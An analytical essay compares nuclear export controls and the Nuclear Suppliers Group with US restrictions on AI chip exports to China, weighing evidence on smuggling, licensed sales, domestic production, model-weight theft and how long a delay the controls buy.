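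Some historical evidence suggests that supplier controls could make weapons programmes harder to detect. Kemp notes that Khan's customers were easier to discover because intelligence agencies were watching Khan. If governments shut down networks like his, future programmes may be developed domestically and remain hidden. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, a harsher form of denial than an export control, appears to have strengthened Iraq's ambitions and pushed it towards centrifuges, which foreign intelligence then missed.

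Restricting supply can also lead states that want no weapon to develop nuclear capability. In the 1950s and 1960s, countries with reactors that ran on enriched uranium in practice had to buy the fuel from the United States or the Soviet Union. Several started centrifuge programmes, at least officially to escape this dependence. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders because it feared it could not meet demand, which made the case for self-sufficiency look stronger. Montgomery argues that a supplier that refuses to export may also give up leverage, a view of what the buyer is doing and even opportunities for sabotage.

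It is unclear how often denial backfires. The American plan to keep Pakistan's engineers busy may well have been sound against a country with weak industry. The risk of backfiring is greater with a country that has good engineers and was buying abroad mainly for convenience.

### Why the small number of nuclear-armed states proves little

Only ten states have ever acquired nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. The NSG is one possible reason the number is so low. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe makes the most developed version of this argument in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She argues, much as Kissinger did, that suppliers competing for sales will loosen their conditions unless a cartel restrains them. She adds that a cartel works only if the great powers cooperate well enough to run one.

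To test the theory, Gheorghe traced the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, then compared the trade with the spread of weapons. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were intense rivals and there was no effective cartel. Two did between 1975 and 1990, after the NSG began. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States had no equal, North Korea acquired nuclear weapons and South Africa gave them up, leaving no net change. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975. Gheorghe expects proliferation to increase again as power spreads among more countries and cooperation becomes harder.

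The timing fits her theory, but three periods are too few to test it well, and the NPT, which came into force just before the slowdown, could also explain it. She also counts whole facilities sold by governments, not components sold by firms or smugglers, so her figures omit most of what Pakistan bought in the late 1970s. This may explain why she calls the early NSG highly effective while Stewart thinks it was barely functional. The NSG could have stopped governments from selling complete plants and still done little about the trade in parts.

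A larger difficulty is that many states with the technology did not want the bomb. Sweden and Italy developed centrifuges, so a lack of centrifuges cannot explain why they have no nuclear weapons. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as countries that explored getting nuclear weapons but went no further, apparently because they had no clear reason to. Kemp puts more weight on alliances, trade and the norm against nuclear weapons. In his account, pressure worked on Taiwan and South Korea because they depended on a strong opponent of proliferation for their security, and sanctions relief helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons program.

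These causes are hard to separate in South Korea's case. Gheorghe treats it as an example of the great powers regulating what a buyer could get, while Kemp treats it as an example of pressure on a dependent ally. The United States was behind both the supply controls and the pressure.

Controls may still have discouraged some leaders from ever starting a weapons programme, and a count of programmes would miss those cases. Supply may also create demand. Sokolski cites contributors including Matthew Fuhrmann, whose book *Atomic Assistance* covers civilian nuclear aid, for the view that the spread of civilian technology makes weapons proliferation more likely. Gheorghe, by contrast, stresses that many states acquire the technology for peaceful reasons and never show any interest in a weapon. If civilian aid sometimes leads states to want weapons, studies that take that desire as given will understate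 what controls achieve.

The case histories give much stronger evidence that supplier controls delay nuclear weapons programmes and make them more expensive than that they prevent proliferation. Where controls did help prevent it, the government was usually also weakly committed, badly organised or open to outside pressure. A good test would compare states that wanted nuclear weapons equally strongly but had different access to suppliers. There are too few such states to make that comparison with confidence.

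### New manufacturing tools and AI

Most of this evidence comes from a period when a weapons programme needed skilled machinists and experienced engineers. That could change, because 3D printing might let a state make parts it would otherwise have to import, and AI systems might supply some of the expertise.

Montgomery expects the net effect of 3D printing and AI on proliferation to be small. Digital designs for parts spread easily, but printing the parts well takes skill, suitable machines and special materials, some of which exporters already control. Orders for those materials can also alert intelligence agencies, as orders for aluminium tubes did in the past. He finds no evidence that 3D printing has increased the risk so far, though the assessment he cites for this dates from 2017. He argues that AI could speed up the design of components but could also help analysts find where a state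 makes them.

His argument is weaker for AI than for printing. It relies on practical knowledge being hard to pass on, and his examples of AI in use concern detection, not advice to engineers. Yet expert advice sped up the programmes in Iraq and South Africa. An AI system that could do the work of those German consultants would remove an obstacle that controls on goods could never keep in place. It would not supply the materials or the workforce, and it might do little for a government that cannot run a large project.

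## Does the nuclear experience apply to AI chips?

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted exports to China of AI chips above certain performance thresholds. It tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, developed a weaker chip for China, the H20, to comply with them. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, Commerce began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. Since January 2026 it has considered sales of the more powerful H200 case by case. Other controls cover the machines that make advanced chips.

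### Why some researchers expect chips to be easier to control

Most of the people who compare these controls with the NSG study AI governance, not nuclear weapons. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which several OpenAI employees co-wrote, starts from three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, comes from physical chips, so governments can keep it from people who want it. This property is called excludability. The paper compares training an AI model to enriching uranium. Both are slow and expensive, and their products have peaceful and harmful uses.

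Sastry and colleagues think chips may even be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making chips have only one. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. To print circuits onto silicon, it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) gives the same range for nuclear goods and puts many steps in the chip supply chain at one to three companies. Belfield also co-wrote the earlier paper, so the two are not independent sources for this argument.

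The number of supplier countries affects how hard it is to control a product. In 1978 Britain had to approach about ten governments to keep Pakistan from buying inverters, an ordinary electrical product, whereas Washington had to persuade only the Netherlands to stop sales of the most advanced lithography machines.

But the count covers only manufacturers, and most leakage happens after they have sold the goods. Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, cloud companies and brokers, any of which can divert them. A dominant supplier also has more political influence than a small one. Emerson could warn of job losses in Swindon, while Nvidia, according to Senator Jim Banks, spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight an earlier chip bill of his.

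The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should treat advanced chips like fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons, tracking them and keeping them away from terrorists and rogue states. They rely mainly on deterrence to deal with rival great powers.

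### Is there anything in AI as scarce as enriched uranium?

The defence policy scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. In their view, enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but nothing in AI does. Chips come closest, but smugglers already move them in bulk, Chinese companies can learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

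This overstates how scarce the nuclear inputs are. Many countries have uranium ore but lack enriched uranium, and if Kemp is right, nearly any state could build simple centrifuges to make it. The most advanced lithography machines, which are used to make leading chips, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. By that standard, leading chips are easier to keep from other states than centrifuges are.

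Comparing chips to uranium causes some of the confusion. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip is where the processing happens, which makes it more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Most of the NSG's difficult cases also involved equipment, not uranium.

Horowitz and Kahn's argument about algorithms is stronger. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not shrink much from year to year, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. Sastry and colleagues agree that progress in hardware and software will erode compute controls. They recommend reviewing control lists at least once a year, but the NSG's last review of enrichment technology took five years. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers could spread a run across many sites.

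Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a nuclear weapon, even an old one, changes a country's position as soon as the country has it, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance, though they allow that superintelligence could change this. On this view, chip controls have no single threshold to keep a country below. Libya got thousands of centrifuge parts but produced no enriched uranium, whereas someone who smuggles a thousand chips can use all thousand. But a leak does not defeat a policy meant to keep a rival's total compute lower than it would otherwise be.

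### Telling military from civilian use

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, offers a more general way to compare technologies, based on whether an outsider can tell military use from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Arms control needs inspections that are intrusive enough to catch cheating but do not expose too many other secrets. Inspectors have to see more when the two uses look alike, and what they see reveals more when the technology is widespread. Agreements are therefore hardest to reach when both conditions hold.

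Nuclear technology does fairly well on both tests, while AI chips do badly. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. But the same AI chip can run a customer service system or help design a weapon, and companies in every industry want AI chips.

These tests count against an NSG for chips more than against the current American controls. The NSG lets members sell a reactor on condition that inspectors can check how the buyer uses it. Belfield proposes something similar for chips: only states whose AI regulation an international agency had certified could import the most advanced ones. That agency would need to see inside data centres. Sastry and colleagues warn that even counting chips on site could reveal sensitive information, and that with current techniques, monitoring what the chips are doing is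 probably too intrusive for other governments to accept. A data centre's size helps a little, because the largest training runs need enormous facilities. Size can therefore help identify leading AI developers, but it can't show whether the chips are being used for military or civilian work.

A ban avoids this problem, since the exporter only needs to know where the chip is. But it also blocks civilian buyers, who then have a reason to smuggle chips or pay for a domestic substitute.

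### A cartel aimed at a rival

The NSG included both superpowers, and the Soviet Union had its own reasons to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Chip controls are aimed at China, the second-largest AI power, which makes chips itself. In this respect, they look more like CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, than like the NSG. France had not wanted the NSG to become another CoCom.

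I think Gheorghe's theory that a supplier cartel needs cooperation between great powers applies only partly to AI chips, though it would seem to predict that controls on them will fail. A cartel needs the cooperation of states that could supply the goods, and for the most advanced chips those are the United States and a few of its partners. Controls would be harder to sustain if China made enough good chips to export them. China would then have little reason to join the cartel, and would be the outside supplier that Kissinger feared France would become.

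Even friendly suppliers have different interests. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give partner countries 150 days to align their rules. Negotiators have already softened its limits on servicing.

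Governments have mostly coordinated AI chip controls outside the older export control groups. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, would be the natural forum, but it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. The United States instead negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan. A small group can move faster, but it cannot claim to speak for most of the world's suppliers, as the NSG eventually could. Sastry and colleagues, citing Stewart, write that nuclear rules also grew out of successive crises and ended up as a patchwork.

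The chip controls Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose would be closer to the NSG, since the United States and China could both want to keep chips from terrorists. But their proposal differs from the present policy, so evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

### How compute reaches China

Nuclear technology leaked through four routes: unlisted goods, hidden purchases of listed goods, suppliers not bound by the rules, and domestic production. All four exist for chips, but they differ in importance.

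Nvidia built the H20 to fall under the American export limit, so China could buy it legally. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, with the total performance of about 220,000 Nvidia H100s. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally permit, with some restrictions on users and purposes. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, complained about Chinese developers renting chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nuclear trade has no good equivalent to renting chips. The output of a rented chip crosses the border as data, but if a state pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium, someone still has to ship the product, and that shipment is itself a controlled export.

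**Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It also puts the publicly alleged cases at nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself. That implies a legal and domestic supply of roughly 1.2 million, from which the following figures follow:

| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | Addition to legal and domestic supply | Share of China's total |
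|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | about 25% | about 20% |
| Median | 660,000 | about 55% | about 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | about 135% | about 57% |

At the median estimate, smuggling increased China's stock by about half. The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press investigations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each might sell, which gives a median of about 700,000. The methods are not fully independent, because some of the same chips may appear in both.

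The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two unproven cases also make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion in servers through a front company. They specifically allege that $510 million worth went to China. In the other, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

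Other evidence supports the claim that smuggling is large, though it doesn't confirm the exact number. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate hearing that he believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

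Smuggled servers are also more useful to their buyers than the centrifuge parts that Khan's network sold to Libya, because a server arrives finished and Chinese companies already know how to use it. Selling the chips is also not illegal once they are in China.

Congress may pass the Chip Security Act, which would make Commerce require some means of checking whether exported chips have been diverted. For example, a chip could send a signal that reports its location. Centrifuges can't do this, but chips are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive. Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that they could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's industry association had called the measures "new,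 untested, and potentially infeasible".

Another option in the bill is "periodic" audits. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a company warned of an audit can move the evidence first, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The committee's text gives Commerce a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill.

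The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The congressional tracker wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Faisal reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China. Faisal also reports that Scott had given the last approval they needed, but Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a more cautious description, that Scott had signalled his support. None of the three measures was law yet.

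**Licensed sales.** The H200 policy resembles the India waiver because the government that pushed hardest for the controls also made the exception. Licensing decisions like this can matter as much as enforcement. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, before pausing production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so this batch alone would nearly equal Epoch AI's low estimate for all chip smuggling through 2025.

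Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China. China had also restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed sales to resume. Beijing may want to protect demand for Chinese chips. Similarly, several countries started centrifuge programmes because they feared depending on American enriched uranium.

**Production in China** is where chip controls seem to work best so far, although domestic production was the hardest route to close in the nuclear case. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an analysis that argues for keeping the controls, assumes that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and will make four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's output would be only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027. The Council attributes this gap to limits on equipment, which have kept Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, on an older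 production process.

These are projections, and they compare Huawei with Nvidia's worldwide sales, not with China's needs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 depended on stockpiled silicon made by TSMC, but expected SMIC to have enough capacity to replace it. China could make many more chips and still fall further behind in total computing power, because Nvidia is improving its chips and making more of them too.

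### Copying the model instead of the chip

A developer can also avoid much of the computing by copying a finished model. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file that a company can publish or a thief can steal. Running a copy takes far less compute than training the model did. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel. Khan's stolen centrifuge designs come closest, but Pakistan needed years of engineering to turn them into a production machine, whereas stolen weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable chips.

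Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, does not require stealing files. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic competes with those companies, and the number of exchanges does not show how much their models improved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Chip controls cannot stop distillation or the theft of model files, although a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of any model it obtains.

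### What the delay is worth

Horowitz and Kahn concede that export controls give the country imposing them time before competitors catch up. Sastry and colleagues likewise suggest that compute controls may delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it. The two sides agree about delay more than the word "nonproliferation" implies.

Delay helped prevent nuclear proliferation mainly when a government gave up its weapons programme before finishing it. China shows no sign of giving up on AI, so the value of a delay depends on how other countries use it. Sastry and colleagues would use the time to prepare defences against dangerous uses of AI. Horowitz and Kahn mention using it to extend a technological lead or win market share.

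The delay may also be short. At the start of 2026, an index that combines many AI benchmarks showed that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Iklé had hoped that nuclear suppliers could gain ten to fifteen years. The seven-month gap doesn't measure the controls' effect, because no one knows how large it would have been without them, and smuggling, rented chips and distillation have all probably narrowed it. The index also compares only the best models, so it would not show whether a chip shortage had kept Chinese companies from serving a good model to as many users.
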